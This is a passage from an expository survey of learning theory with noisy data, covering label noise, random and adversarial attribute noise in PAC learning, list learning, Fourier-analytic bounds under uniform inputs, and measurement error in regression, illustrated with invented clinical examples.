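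Bounded noise also seems too strict, since some images mislead most people. Zhu and colleagues fitted one model to the clean labels and one to the "worst" labels, and compared their predicted probabilities. They conjecture that the most likely label differs between the two for at most 4 percent of images, although 40 percent of the labels are wrong. For the other images, the share with a weak signal decreases gradually, as a Tsybakov-type condition requires. These are estimates from fitted models, so errors in either model affect them.

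The same paper gives a practical reason to care about that small share. Its method extracts image features with DINOv2, a network trained without labels on a large outside collection of images, then fits an ordinary logistic regression to the noisy labels. It classified 95.7 percent of test images correctly when trained on the "worst" labels and 98.7 percent when trained on the majority vote. The best specialized method on the public leaderboard at the time scored 96.3 and 97.7 percent, but did not use the outside images.

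The most recent comparable study, *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (June 2026), uses simulated errors and measures how much the error probabilities vary between images of the same class. This variation would be zero under class-conditional noise, but it was positive in every setting. The paper also compares its simulated labels with the repeated human labels in CIFAR-10H and finds that mild corruptions generally come closest to human disagreement. These results show that the simulator produces the intended kind of noise, but they add no new observations of human annotators.

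The causes of human errors are less clear. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) notes that researchers often assume random or class-conditional flips because they understand the real mechanisms poorly. GLAD, a model from 2009, relates errors to the annotator's ability and the item's difficulty. For two classes, the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(−ab)), where a is the annotator's ability and b is the item's easiness. For any annotator with positive ability, the flip rate is below one half but approaches it on the hardest items, so GLAD fits Tsybakov noise better than bounded noise when hard items are rare.

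GLAD assumes that annotators' errors are independent given the item and the annotators' abilities, and it cannot represent an image that misleads nearly everyone. In CIFAR-10N, all three workers agreed on 60.27 percent of the images and were all correct on 59.79 percent, so on about 240 images they independently chose the same wrong label. Some apparent errors of this kind may not be errors. In CIFAR-100, several pictures with the official label "flatfish" show a man holding the fish, and annotators tended to answer "man".

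## Boolean attributes flipped at random

In every model so far, only the labels contained errors. With attribute noise, the labels are correct but the attributes may be wrong, as when a nurse ticks "cough" for a patient without one or a thermometer reads normal for a patient with a fever. The theory began with yes-or-no attributes. Uniform attribute noise flips each of a record's n attributes independently with the same probability p. Product noise also flips them independently, but each attribute i has its own rate pᵢ.

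The goal is still a rule that is accurate for clean cases, here patients with correct attributes. Cheraghchi, Grigorescu and colleagues (2020), in *List Learning with Attribute Noise*, point out that this goal suits someone who wants to know how the true attributes determine the label. A clinic that will keep using the same faulty thermometer has an easier problem, because it only needs a rule that predicts well from faulty readings, and its training records already come from the distribution of those readings.

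### Why a flipped attribute is not like a flipped label

Suppose a virus always causes both fever and cough, and no other patient on a ward has both, so the true rule is the conjunction "fever and cough". In this invented example, 80 percent of the patients have the virus, 5 percent have only a fever, 5 percent have only a cough and 10 percent have neither. If noise flips each symptom with probability 0.1, the records look like this:

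| Recorded symptoms | Share of records | Share of these with the virus |
|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 65.8% | 98% |
| Fever only | 12.2% | 59% |
| Cough only | 12.2% | 59% |
| Neither | 9.8% | 8% |

The true rule disagrees with 16.2 percent of the records. The rule "fever" disagrees with only 14.0 percent, although it is wrong for 5 percent of the actual patients. With unlimited data, ERM over conjunctions would therefore choose a wrong rule. Random label flips at the same 10 percent rate cannot cause this, because they preserve the ranking of rules.

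Flipping a label leaves the patient's recorded attributes x unchanged, and the correct label stays in the majority at every x. Flipping an attribute changes x, so the patient is grouped with others who may have a different label. How many wrong labels appear at a given x then depends on how common each kind of patient is. Here, most "fever only" records belong to virus patients whose cough went unrecorded. The same noise does no such damage on a ward where 20 percent of patients have the virus, 10 percent have only a fever, 10 percent have only a cough and 60 percent have neither symptom. The true rule disagrees with 6.2 percent of that ward's records, while the rule "fever" disagrees with 18 percent.

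Long conjunctions are especially sensitive to attribute noise. A positive patient's record satisfies a rule with ten attributes only if all ten are intact, which happens 35 percent of the time at p = 0.1. A single flipped attribute can also ruin the standard elimination algorithm for conjunctions, just as a single flipped label can. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) shows that the algorithm needs a sample of order only (n + log(1/δ))/ε on clean data. But one missed fever in a positive example makes it delete "fever" from the rule permanently. At a flip rate of 1 percent, a literal (an attribute or its negation) that belongs in the rule has a 0.7 percent chance of surviving 500 positive examples.

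Minimizing disagreements does work when the noise is very low. Suppose the true rule has at most k attributes, none of them negated, and the learner tries all rules of that form. If no flip rate exceeds ε/(2k), the noise changes any such rule's prediction with probability at most ε/2. The true rule disagrees with at most a fraction ε/2 of the records, and every rule with a true error above ε disagrees with more than ε/2. For ten attributes and ε = 0.05, this guarantee requires flip rates of at most 0.25 percent.

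### Recovering the clean statistics

A learner that estimates frequencies, as in Kearns's statistical-query model, can tolerate far more noise. It can sort the records into positives and negatives without error because the labels are correct.

Every virus patient on the ward has a fever and a cough, so these symptoms are missing from virus patients' records only when noise has flipped them. Suppose that 30 percent of virus patients have no headache. At p = 0.1, fever is absent from 10 percent of their records, cough from 10 percent and headache from 34 percent. In general, a literal that is false for a share a of the positive patients is false in a share

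p + (1 − 2p)a

of their records. This is never below p, and it equals p for the literals in the true rule. The lowest frequency therefore reveals the flip rate, and the literals close to it form the rule. Only a rule with no literals at all escapes this argument, and the learner would recognize that case because every patient would be positive.

Goldman and Sloan (1992) proved in *Can PAC Learning Algorithms Tolerate Random Attribute Noise?* that conjunctions are learnable at any unknown uniform noise rate p below one half. The calculation above shows why the learner does not need the rate in advance, and it also gives a rough sample size. To keep the total error below ε, the learner must detect when one of up to n literals is false for about ε/n of the positive patients. The noise shrinks that signal to (1−2p)ε/n, so on the order of n² ln(n/δ)/(ε²(1−2p)²) positive examples are enough.

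The earliest positive result, in *Learning K-DNF with Noise in the Attributes* (Shackelford and Volper, 1988), covered a larger class of rules but assumed a known noise rate. These rules predict "positive" if at least one of several conditions holds, where each condition is a conjunction of at most k literals. An example with k = 2 is "fever and cough, or headache and rash". No condition in the correct rule holds for a negative patient, so with clean data a learner can list all conditions of this size, at most about (2n)^k, and discard any that holds for some negative patient.

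With noisy data, the learner has to estimate how often each condition truly holds among negatives. On the first ward, 5 percent of the negative patients' records show both fever and cough, although no negative patient has both. The same records show fever alone in 25 percent of cases, cough alone in 25 percent and neither in 45 percent. A known 4 × 4 matrix turns the true frequencies into these recorded ones, and inverting it gives the true frequency of "fever and cough":

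(0.81 × 0.05 − 0.09 × 0.25 − 0.09 × 0.25 + 0.01 × 0.45) / 0.64 = 0.

The condition therefore stays in the rule. The inversion can magnify sampling errors by a factor of 1/(1−2p) for each attribute in the condition. At p = 0.1, the combined factor is about 1.6 for two attributes and 87 for twenty, so the method is practical only for conditions with few attributes.

The same correction works for product noise if the learner knows every rate, because each attribute then contributes its own pᵢ to the matrix. *On Learning from Noisy and Incomplete Examples* (Decatur and Gennaro, 1995) gives efficient algorithms for conjunctions and for Shackelford and Volper's class in this setting. Decatur's thesis, *Efficient Learning from Faulty Data* (1995), presents the first automatic conversion of statistical-query algorithms into ones that tolerate attribute noise.

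### Unequal rates that the learner does not know

Under product noise with unknown rates, the lowest frequency no longer identifies the rule. If headache is absent from 34 percent of the virus patients' records, it may be a symptom that 30 percent of them lack, recorded with 10 percent noise, or one that all of them have, recorded with 34 percent noise. Goldman and Sloan proved that in such cases no algorithm can guarantee high accuracy, however much data it has.

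The proof needs only two attributes. Half of all patients have x₁ = 1, and x₂ is a copy of x₁ that differs from it with probability q = 0.1, independently of the value of x₁. Consider two worlds with this same clean distribution of attributes:

| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| True label | x₁ | x₂ |
| Flip rate of x₁ | 0.1 | 0 |
| Flip rate of x₂ | 0 | 0.1 |

In the first world, noise makes the recorded x₁ differ from the label in 10 percent of cases. The recorded x₂ independently differs from the label in 10 percent of cases because x₂ is an imperfect copy of it. In the second world, x₁ is the imperfect copy and x₂ is the noisy attribute, but the distribution of records is the same. In both worlds, both attributes match the label in 81 percent of cases, only x₁ matches in 9 percent, only x₂ matches in 9 percent, and neither matches in 1 percent.

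A learner cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it must choose its rule in the same way in both. For the 10 percent of patients whose true attributes differ, any prediction is wrong in one of the worlds. The rule's errors in the two worlds therefore add up to at least q, so in one of them the error is at least q/2, or 5 percent. A guarantee of error below ε is impossible once q reaches 2ε. For example, a flip rate of 2 percent on a single attribute rules out a guarantee of error below 1 percent.

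Learning theorists call this the method of induced distributions. They choose two or more target rules, together with clean distributions and noise, so that the learner's data follow the same distribution in every case but no hypothesis is accurate for all the targets. The earlier example of two clinics with unknown class-dependent flip rates used the same idea.

Uniform noise rules out this pair of worlds. If both attributes had a flip rate of 0.1, the attribute that determines the label would differ from the label in 10 percent of the records, and its imperfect copy would differ in 18 percent. Knowing each attribute's flip rate would also distinguish the two worlds, but knowing only an upper limit of 0.1 would not, because both worlds satisfy it. Bshouty, Jackson and Tamon (2001), in *Uniform-Distribution Attribute Noise Learnability*, describe Decatur and Gennaro's algorithms as needing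 only such a limit, but that description cannot be right for arbitrary distributions at these rates.

A single clean record in which x₁ and x₂ differ is enough to show which one determines the label, and 30 clean records have a 96 percent chance of including one. Missing values do much less harm than flipped ones. If x₁ were blank in 10 percent of the records instead of wrong, it would match the label in every other record in the first world but not in the second.

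### Malicious noise

Goldman and Sloan describe product noise as "nearly as harmful as malicious noise". In the malicious noise model, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985, an adversary may replace randomly selected examples entirely. The adversary may know the target rule, the clean distribution and the state of the learning algorithm.

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li developed the method of induced distributions to prove the limit on tolerable malicious noise, ε/(1+ε). Diochnos gives a simpler version of the proof, which two rules from the ward can illustrate. Suppose the true rule is either "fever" or "fever and cough", and 95 percent of patients have both symptoms while the other 5 percent have only a fever. A rule that is wrong about the fever-only patients has an error of 5 percent, so a learner that must keep its error below 5 percent has to classify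 them correctly.

Whenever possible, the adversary submits a fever-only patient with the wrong label. Suppose that 100 of 2,100 records are corrupt. The 2,000 honest records include 100 fever-only patients with the right label, so the learner sees 100 positive and 100 negative fever-only patients whichever rule is true. The corrupt share, 100/2,100 or 4.8 percent, equals ε/(1+ε) for ε = 0.05. If the adversary can corrupt more than 100 records, it can submit honest examples for the rest.

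A learner can come fairly close to this limit. Kearns and Li also proved that, for a finite class, any rule that nearly minimizes disagreements on a large enough sample is accurate if the malicious rate is below ε/4. Finding such a rule may take an exhaustive search.

For conjunctions under an arbitrary distribution of the attributes, the results compare as follows:

| Type of noise | Rate at which error below 5 percent becomes impossible |
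|---|---|
| Random label flips | 50% |
| Uniform attribute noise, rate unknown | 50% |
| Product attribute noise, rates known | 50% |
| Product attribute noise, rates unknown | 10% at the latest |
| Malicious noise | 4.8% at the latest |

Goldman and Sloan's comparison of product noise with malicious noise is fair in that both limits shrink in proportion to ε, while the others stay at one half, but the reasons differ. Product noise is harmful because the learner does not know the rates, and the limit of 2ε no longer applies if it does know them. Knowing the rate of malicious noise does not help, because the rate is the same for both target rules in Kearns and Li's proof. A malicious rate also counts corrupt examples, whereas a product rate counts flips of one attribute, so with 100 attributes and a rate of 10 percent for each, practically every record contains an error.

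Malicious noise is particularly damaging for learners that use only positive examples, such as the elimination algorithm. Kearns and Li showed that for conjunctions over n attributes, such a learner cannot tolerate a malicious rate of ε/(n−1). With 100 attributes and ε = 0.05, that rate is about 1 example in 2,000. Under uniform attribute noise, by contrast, positive examples are enough to identify the literals at any noise rate below one half, because the noise does not change their labels.

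Nasty noise is a stronger model in which the adversary inspects the whole sample and chooses which examples to corrupt. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) compares nasty noise with malicious noise. According to Diochnos, the answer depends on whether the learner must succeed under every distribution of the attributes or only a particular one.

Malicious attribute noise lies between random attribute noise and full malicious noise. The adversary may change the attributes of randomly selected examples in any way, but not their labels. In 1988, Robert Sloan claimed to have a polynomial-time algorithm that, under this noise, learned the class Shackelford and Volper studied and its mirror image, in which every one of several short "or" conditions must hold. Sloan withdrew the claim in *Corrigendum to Types of Noise in Data for Concept Learning* (1992), stating that the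 algorithm "does not work" and that whether such an algorithm exists was an open question.

The question still seems to be open, though the only evidence is that neither Cheraghchi and colleagues nor Diochnos mentions a solution when discussing attribute noise. It presumably concerns fairly high noise rates, because very low ones can already be handled efficiently. Any algorithm that tolerates full malicious noise also tolerates attribute-only noise, and Kearns and Li note that an efficient algorithm by Valiant for conjunctions achieves the best malicious noise rate possible with positive examples alone. That rate is very low, as the figure of 1 in 2,000 shows. At higher rates, the obstacle may be computational. Kearns and Li proved that, under full malicious noise, efficiently approaching the optimal rate with conjunctions as hypotheses is at least as hard as improving on the best approximation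 then known for set cover, a classic optimization problem.

### Learning a list of rules

Cheraghchi and colleagues responded to the impossibility result by letting the learner output a list of hypotheses. The learner succeeds if the list contains an accurate hypothesis for every combination of target rule, clean distribution and noise that could have produced the data. In the two-world example, the list "x₁, x₂" is enough. The idea comes from coding theory, where a receiver who cannot decode a garbled message uniquely may still be able to list the few messages that could have been sent. A scientist could treat the list as a set of theories to test and use a small clean sample to pick out the right one.

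A list is useful only if it is short, but for many classes it has to be long. Suppose there are ten pairs of attributes like x₁ and x₂, and the true rule uses one attribute from each pair. The noise can make the two attributes in every pair look alike in the records, which leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rules. One hypothesis can be accurate for several rules if they are similar enough, so proving that the list must be long also requires showing that the rules are far apart.

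Cheraghchi and colleagues prove this for several classes:

- For parity functions, the list must grow exponentially with n at any positive noise rate, if ε is below about 1/4.
- For majority votes, it must grow exponentially with n if ε is below a constant times the square root of the noise rate.
- For conjunctions of k attributes, some clean distributions require a list that grows exponentially with k when the noise rate is 1/k and ε is less than an eighth of that.

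These bounds apply whatever form the hypotheses take, so a learner cannot avoid them by using decision trees or neural networks.

Their positive result is for conjunctions of at most k attributes. The flip rates may be unknown and different, as long as they all stay below one half by some margin γ. The main condition is on the clean distribution: any two attributes must be independent of each other. The algorithm then works in four steps:

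1. Among the positive examples, look for attributes whose recorded values are pairwise independent. Every attribute in the true rule passes this test, because it always equals 1 in a positive example and only independent noise makes its recorded value vary.
2. Discard the attributes whose recorded frequency hardly depends on the label. Leaving them out of the rule causes little error.
3. Handle the case of a nearly constant label separately, by adding a constant prediction to the list.
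4. Output every conjunction of at most k of the remaining attributes.

The list stays manageable because few attributes can remain after the second step. Suppose r attributes remain, and each is more common among positives than in the whole population by at least s. Positive records then contain at least rs more of these attributes on average than records in the whole population, while the standard deviation of the count is at most √r/2. If r were very large, the counts for positives would barely overlap with those for the whole population, which is impossible because positives are a substantial part of that population. By Chebyshev's inequality, r can be at most 66 if 20 percent of cases are positive and s is 0.3.

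The numbers can still be large, however. With 66 attributes, there are about 48,000 conjunctions of one to three attributes. The algorithm's running time is polynomial in n for any fixed k, but it includes a factor of (k/(εγ))^k. Choosing from a long list is less of a problem, because the number of clean examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

The independence condition is a strong restriction, because it excludes the distribution used in the impossibility proof, where x₁ and x₂ agree 90 percent of the time. If all the attributes are independent, conjunctions can be learned without a list. An attribute outside the true rule is then independent of the label, and remains so after noise is added. An attribute in the rule is more common among positive examples than negative ones, and noise at rate pᵢ multiplies this difference by 1−2pᵢ, which shrinks it but does not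 remove it. The learner can therefore keep exactly the attributes whose frequency differs between positive and negative examples, without knowing any of the noise rates.

In some applications, the experimenter can arrange this independence. In the published version of their paper, Cheraghchi and colleagues (2021) discuss group testing, in which a laboratory mixes specimens into pools and a pool tests positive if any specimen in it is infected. Finding the infected specimens means learning a rule of the form "specimen 3 or specimen 8 or specimen 20", which is a conjunction with the roles of 0 and 1 reversed. The attributes record which specimens went into each pool, and the laboratory can choose these at random. Attribute noise represents specimens that fail to register, for example because of dilution. Here, the algorithm returns one set of suspects that contains all the infected specimens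 and is not much larger than necessary.

Cheraghchi and colleagues leave open whether conjunctions of a few attributes, or threshold rules such as "at least three of these five symptoms", are list-learnable without the independence condition. There seems to have been little progress on either question since. There is also no known counterpart to the VC dimension, that is, no single number that determines which classes have short lists under attribute noise.

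## Attribute noise when inputs are uniformly distributed

Conjunctions become learnable without a list of hypotheses when all the attributes are independent. The problem is simpler still if every combination of the n yes-or-no attributes is equally likely, as if each attribute were set by a fair coin toss. In 1999 Bshouty and colleagues showed that attribute noise becomes a form of label noise under this assumption. The noise can follow almost any pattern, and flips of different attributes may be correlated, as long as the flips do not depend on the true attributes.

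### From attribute noise to label noise

Write X for a patient's true attributes and A for a random vector with a 1 wherever the noise flips an attribute. The record is then X⊕A, and the learner sees it with the correct label f(X). The lemma of Bshouty and colleagues is that

(X⊕A, f(X)) and (X, f(X⊕A)) have the same distribution.

The left side is a noisy record with a clean label, and the right side is a clean record with the label of a different point, X⊕A.

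For any fixed pattern of flips a, X⊕a is uniform because flipping only rearranges the 2ⁿ equally likely combinations. The pair (X⊕A, A) therefore has the same distribution as (X, A). The map (x, a) → (x, f(x⊕a)) turns (X, A) into (X, f(X⊕A)). It turns (X⊕A, A) into (X⊕A, f(X)), because flipping the same attributes twice restores them.

The learner can thus treat its records as accurate and its labels as noisy. The flip rate at x is the probability that f(x⊕A) differs from f(x), so it depends on both the instance and the unknown rule. For the rule "fever and cough" with independent flips at rate p = 0.1, the rates are:

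| Recorded symptoms | Label under the true rule | Chance of the opposite label |
|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | positive | 19% |
| Fever only | negative | 9% |
| Cough only | negative | 9% |
| Neither | negative | 1% |

All four rates are below one half, so the true rule is also the best rule for the noisy data. On the earlier ward, most "fever only" records were positive, so the true rule was not the best. The rates can exceed one half even when inputs are uniform. If the true rule is a conjunction of ten attributes, a record that shows all ten has a positive label only 35 percent of the time.

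The lemma needs uniformity because attribute noise usually changes the distribution of the attributes, while label noise never does. For example, if 30 percent of patients have a fever, flipping each fever record with probability 0.1 raises the recorded share to 34 percent. When noise flips each attribute independently at a rate strictly between 0 and 1, it leaves only the uniform distribution unchanged.

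### How noise shrinks parities

To see which rules suffer most, it helps to write them as sums of parity functions. With labels +1 and −1, let χ_S(x) be +1 if an even number of the attributes in the set S equal 1, and −1 if an odd number do. Under the uniform distribution, two different parities agree on exactly half of the inputs, so they are uncorrelated. Every rule f is a unique weighted sum of the 2ⁿ parities:

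f(x) = Σ f̂(S) χ_S(x), where f̂(S) = E[f(X)χ_S(X)].

These weights are the Fourier coefficients of f, and their squares add up to 1. For example, the rule "fever and cough" equals −½ − ½χ_fever − ½χ_cough + ½χ_both.

Parities respond to noise in a simple way, because χ_S(x⊕a) = χ_S(x)χ_S(a). Averaging over the noise therefore multiplies each coefficient by E[χ_S(A)] and does not mix it with any other. If the flips are independent, each attribute in S contributes a factor of (1−p) − p, so the coefficient of a parity on k attributes shrinks by

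(1−2p)^k.

At p = 0.1, the average label under the rule "fever and cough" becomes −0.5 − 0.4χ_fever − 0.4χ_cough + 0.32χ_both. For a record with both symptoms, this average is 0.62, which corresponds to an 81 percent chance of a positive label, as in the table.

When the rule is itself a parity, the flip rate is the same at every x. Attribute noise then becomes exactly random classification noise, at rate ρ = (1 − (1−2p)^k)/2. The last column here is 1/(1−2ρ)², the factor by which such noise multiplies the main term in the sample size:

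| Attributes in the parity | Shrinking factor at p = 0.1 | Equivalent label noise | Increase in sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.107 | 0.446 | 87 |
| 50 | 0.000014 | 0.499993 | 4.9 billion |

Correlated flips can remove all information about a parity. Arpe (2005), in *Learning Juntas in the Presence of Noise*, gives an example with two attributes. The noise flips neither with probability 1/2, only the first with probability 3/8, and only the second with probability 1/8. Each attribute is right more often than not, but exactly one of them is wrong half of the time, so their noisy parity matches the true parity only half of the time. Even a learner who knows these probabilities exactly cannot distinguish the parity rule from its opposite.

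### The noisy distance

Whether a learner can separate two rules depends on how different their noisy data look. Bshouty and colleagues define the noisy distance between f and g as

Δ(f, g) = ½ E_X | E_A[f(X⊕A) − g(X⊕A)] |.

This distance is the average over x of the absolute difference between the chance of a positive label under f and the chance under g. It equals the total variation distance between the two noisy distributions. Without noise, it is the share of inputs on which f and g disagree.

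A lower bound on the sample size follows. Suppose that f and g disagree on more than a share 2ε of the inputs, so that no hypothesis is within ε of both. If f is the true rule, a successful learner outputs a hypothesis close to f with probability at least 1−δ. If g is the true rule, it does so with probability at most δ. Now replace the m examples of f by examples of g, one at a time. Each replacement changes the probability of any given outcome by at most Δ, so all m together change it by at most mΔ. Hence 1 − 2δ ≤ mΔ, or

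m ≥ (1 − 2δ)/Δ(f, g).

Arpe (2006), in *Learning Concepts with Few Unknown Relevant Attributes from Noisy Data*, states the bound with the same dependence on ε and δ, and calculates that the noisy distance between two parities, each on k attributes, is ½(1−2p)^k. For k = 50, p = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound implies that the learner needs at least 126,000 examples. This is a large underestimate, since the equivalent label noise in the table implies that the learner needs billions. The noisy distance is less useful for exact figures than for showing when the sample size must grow faster than any polynomial.

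### Why parities are unlearnable

Without noise, about n examples are enough to learn a parity on n attributes. Bshouty and colleagues proved that almost any attribute noise makes the class of all parities unlearnable from polynomially many examples, even if the learner knows the noise distribution and has unlimited computing time.

The proof averages the squared shrinking factor over all 2ⁿ parities. Let A and B be independent draws of the noise. The squared factor of χ_S is E[χ_S(A)]·E[χ_S(B)] = E[χ_S(A⊕B)]. Averaged over all sets S, χ_S(A⊕B) is 1 if A = B and 0 otherwise. So the average squared factor is the probability that A = B, which is at most the probability of the most likely pattern of flips.

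With 100 attributes and independent flips at rate 0.1, two independent draws of the noise coincide with probability 0.82¹⁰⁰, or about 2.4 in a billion. This probability falls exponentially as the number of attributes n grows, and the class contains many pairs of parities whose noisy distance is negligible. Knowing the noise distribution doesn't help the learner distinguish the parities in such a pair, because they produce almost the same data.

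The exceptions are noise distributions that put substantial probability on some particular pattern. Suppose a faulty machine inverts all 100 attributes in one record in ten and leaves the other records intact. Each attribute is wrong 10 percent of the time, as it would be with independent flips at that rate. But the shrinking factor of a parity is now 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 if it involves an even number of attributes, and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 if it involves an odd number. The noise rate per attribute therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much damage the noise does.

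With attribute noise, the equivalent label noise approaches one half as the parity gets longer, so each example carries less information about the parity. When parity is learned with a fixed rate of label noise, a modest sample contains enough information and the difficulty is computational. For a fixed n, some information survives attribute noise. Arpe proves that if the flips are independent, with known rates other than one half, enough data will identify any rule exactly.

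### Monotone functions

A rule is monotone if changing an attribute from 0 to 1 never changes the label from positive to negative. Bshouty and colleagues point out that monotone rules remain weakly learnable under any attribute noise, known or unknown. Weak learning requires only an error slightly below one half.

The argument uses a 1998 result by Blum, Burch and Langford. They showed that under the uniform distribution, one of three simple rules always predicts a monotone function slightly better than chance: "always positive", "always negative" or the majority vote of all the attributes. Attribute noise leaves the labels intact, so the learner can test the two constant rules by counting positives. If neither works, it outputs the majority vote. With 101 attributes and the true rule "fever", half of the labels are positive and the majority vote is right 54 percent of the time.

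This learner tolerates so much noise because it does not use the recorded attributes. It would do equally well if every record were random bits, in which case no learner could distinguish the rule "fever" from the rule "cough". Boosting cannot be relied on to make this weak learner accurate, because boosting reweights the examples and the learner's guarantee applies only to the uniform distribution.

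To be accurate, a learner needs some knowledge of the noise, even when the records contain plenty of information. Bshouty and colleagues compare an attribute that is always recorded correctly with one that is always inverted. A learner who does not know which case applies cannot choose between "fever" and "no fever".

Weak learning extends beyond monotone rules. In *Uniform-Distribution Learnability of Noisy Linear Threshold Functions with Restricted Focus of Attention*, Jackson gives simple, fast algorithms for learning weighted votes of the attributes, where the weights may be negative. These algorithms tolerate unknown attribute noise at an essentially optimal rate. For malicious noise, Jackson proves tolerance only up to a rate of order 1/√n.

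### Learning from a few coefficients

Linial, Mansour and Nisan published an algorithm in 1993 for learning rules that depend mainly on a short list of Fourier coefficients. The learner estimates each listed coefficient by averaging the label times the corresponding parity over the sample, then predicts the sign of the resulting weighted sum of parities. This works if the squares of the listed coefficients add up to nearly 1.

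Attribute noise multiplies the limit of the same average by a known factor, (1−2p)^k. If an independent process also flips labels at rate ρ, the average converges to (1−2ρ)(1−2p)^k f̂(S), and the learner recovers f̂(S) by dividing by the first two factors. For "fever and cough" with p = 0.1 and clean labels, the average for the parity of both symptoms would be about 0.32, and the learner would recover 0.32/0.64 = 0.5.

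Arpe proves that if M listed coefficients account for at least 1−ε of the total, a sample of

m ≥ 2M ln(2M/δ) / (ε λ² (1−2ρ)²)

is enough for an error of at most 2ε, where λ is the smallest shrinking factor on the list. With 20 attributes, there are 211 parities on at most two of them. If these account for 95 percent of the total, the formula gives about 186,000 examples for a guaranteed error of 10 percent at p = 0.1 with clean labels, compared with 76,000 without any noise.

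Bshouty and colleagues wanted an upper bound in terms of the noisy distance, to match their lower bound. The proof in their October 2001 draft has a gap, which is marked as a flaw in a margin note. The proof allows one listed coefficient to shrink almost to zero and recovers its size from the others, because the squares of the coefficients must add up to nearly 1. But this doesn't give the coefficient's sign, and finding the sign may take more examples than any polynomial in 1/Δ.

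The published theorem, as Arpe restates it, avoids this problem by requiring the class to contain every parity on the list and the opposite of every rule in the class. The noisy distance between a parity and its opposite is the absolute value of the parity's shrinking factor, so no listed factor can be smaller in absolute value than the smallest noisy distance in the class. Under these conditions, the sample size and running time are polynomial in M, 1/ε, log(1/δ), 1/(1−2ρ) and 1/Δ. Every learner needs on the order of 1/Δ examples, so no method can improve the dependence on 1/Δ by more than a polynomial.

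Arpe's own version drops both conditions by using λ directly. It applies, for example, to logical circuits with a constant number of layers, where the list contains parities on at most polylogarithmically many attributes. If the flip rates are known and are at most some constant less than one half, the running time stays quasi-polynomial, as it is without noise. Arpe also cites a 2004 result by Miyata, Tarui and Tomita that the learner does not need to know the rate if it is the same for every attribute.

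### Noise sensitivity

The noise sensitivity of a rule is the probability that random flips change its value on a uniformly random input. *Average sensitivity and noise sensitivity of polynomial threshold functions* (2009) lists its uses in percolation theory, the analysis of Boolean functions and learning theory. By the lemma, it is also the average rate of label noise that the learner faces:

NS_p(f) = ½ − ½ Σ (1−2p)^|S| f̂(S)².

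If noise flips each attribute independently with probability p = 0.1, the label changes with probability 9.5 percent for "fever and cough", 10 percent for "fever", about 20 percent for a majority vote of many attributes and 44.6 percent for a parity of ten. For a conjunction of ten attributes, the probability is only 0.13 percent, because records that show all ten are rare. On those records, however, noise changes the label about 65 percent of the time.

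*From Approximation to Emergence* compares noise to a low-pass filter, which removes the parities on many attributes and keeps those on few. The formula also implies that parities on k or more attributes account for at most 2NS_p(f)/(1 − (1−2p)^k) of a rule's total. For example, if a rule's noise sensitivity is 2 percent at p = 0.01, parities on 50 or more attributes account for at most 6.3 percent. A learner can therefore approximate rules with low noise sensitivity using parities on few attributes, which attribute noise shrinks least.

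At the other extreme, some sequences of rules have weight that moves to ever larger parities as n grows. *Oded Schramm's contributions to noise sensitivity* (2010) surveys such rules, many of which come from percolation, the study of random connections across a grid. Under a fixed flip rate, the records eventually contain almost no information about the label except its overall frequency. The noisy distance between two such rules with equal frequencies tends to zero, so the number of examples needed to tell them apart grows without limit.

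Noise sensitivity matters for other input distributions too. Cheraghchi and colleagues use it to prove that parities and majority votes need long lists of hypotheses. Replacing a rule's attributes with imperfect copies has the same effect as adding noise, so a noise-sensitive rule changes a lot, and no single hypothesis can cover both the original and the changed rule.

### Few relevant attributes and biased inputs

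Many rules depend on only d of the n attributes. Applying the coefficient method directly would require a sample that grows roughly like n^d. Arpe first finds the relevant attributes and then estimates coefficients for those alone, so the required sample grows with n only as a power of log n.

For monotone rules, every relevant attribute is correlated with the label, so the search needs only single-attribute parities. By Arpe's formula, finding three relevant attributes with 95 percent confidence, with clean labels and p = 0.1, takes about 8,500 examples when there are 1,000 attributes and about 14,000 when there are a million. Parities on d attributes are much harder to find because, under uniform inputs, no smaller set of attributes has any correlation with the label, and the search takes about n^d steps.

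Arpe also extends the method to independent but biased attributes. The lemma no longer holds, but the learner can still divide out the shrinking factor, since χ_S(x⊕a) = χ_S(x)χ_S(a) for every x. However, parities of biased attributes are correlated with one another, so each measured correlation mixes several coefficients. Arpe separates the coefficients by working from small sets to larger ones, and the estimation errors accumulate. For monotone rules, the guarantee requires each attribute to equal 1 with a known probability between 0.2764 and 0.7236, and the sample size is polynomial in 2^(d²).

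Parities are easier to learn, however, when the attributes are biased. If each symptom independently occurs in 70 percent of patients, the label of a three-attribute parity is correlated with each of those three attributes and with no others. The learner can then find them one at a time, which is impossible when inputs are uniform. Arpe shows that this method works for parities on few attributes even when both the attributes and the labels are noisy.

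## Measurement error in numerical attributes

Thermometers, blood tests and food questionnaires give readings that are a little too high or too low. Statisticians call learning from such inputs an errors-in-variables problem. In the classical model, the learner observes Z = X + U, where X is the true value and the error U has mean zero and is independent of both X and the label Y. The label is often numerical too, in which case the goal is to predict it with the smallest expected squared error.

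As with yes-or-no attributes, this error causes a distribution shift only if the clinic records its test inputs differently from its training inputs. If it keeps the same thermometer, ordinary regression on the recorded values estimates E[Y|Z], the best possible prediction from a recorded value. Carroll, Delaigle and Hall note in *Nonparametric Prediction in Measurement Error Models* that the learner rarely needs to correct for the error in this case. If the clinic buys a perfect thermometer, the best prediction becomes E[Y|X], but the clinic has no records of X.

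### Why the slope shrinks

Suppose Y = βX + ε, where X has variance 1, U has variance 0.25, and ε is independent of both. With unlimited data, least squares returns the covariance of the input and the label, divided by the variance of the input. The error adds nothing to the covariance because it is unrelated to Y, but it does add to the variance:

Cov(Z, Y)/Var(Z) = β/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8β.

Epidemiologists call this attenuation or regression dilution. More data does not remove it.

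If the true slope β is 1, using a slope of 0.8 on clean inputs adds 0.04 to the expected squared error. On inputs with the same noise as the training data, 0.8 is the best slope, and using the true slope instead adds 0.05 to the expected squared error.

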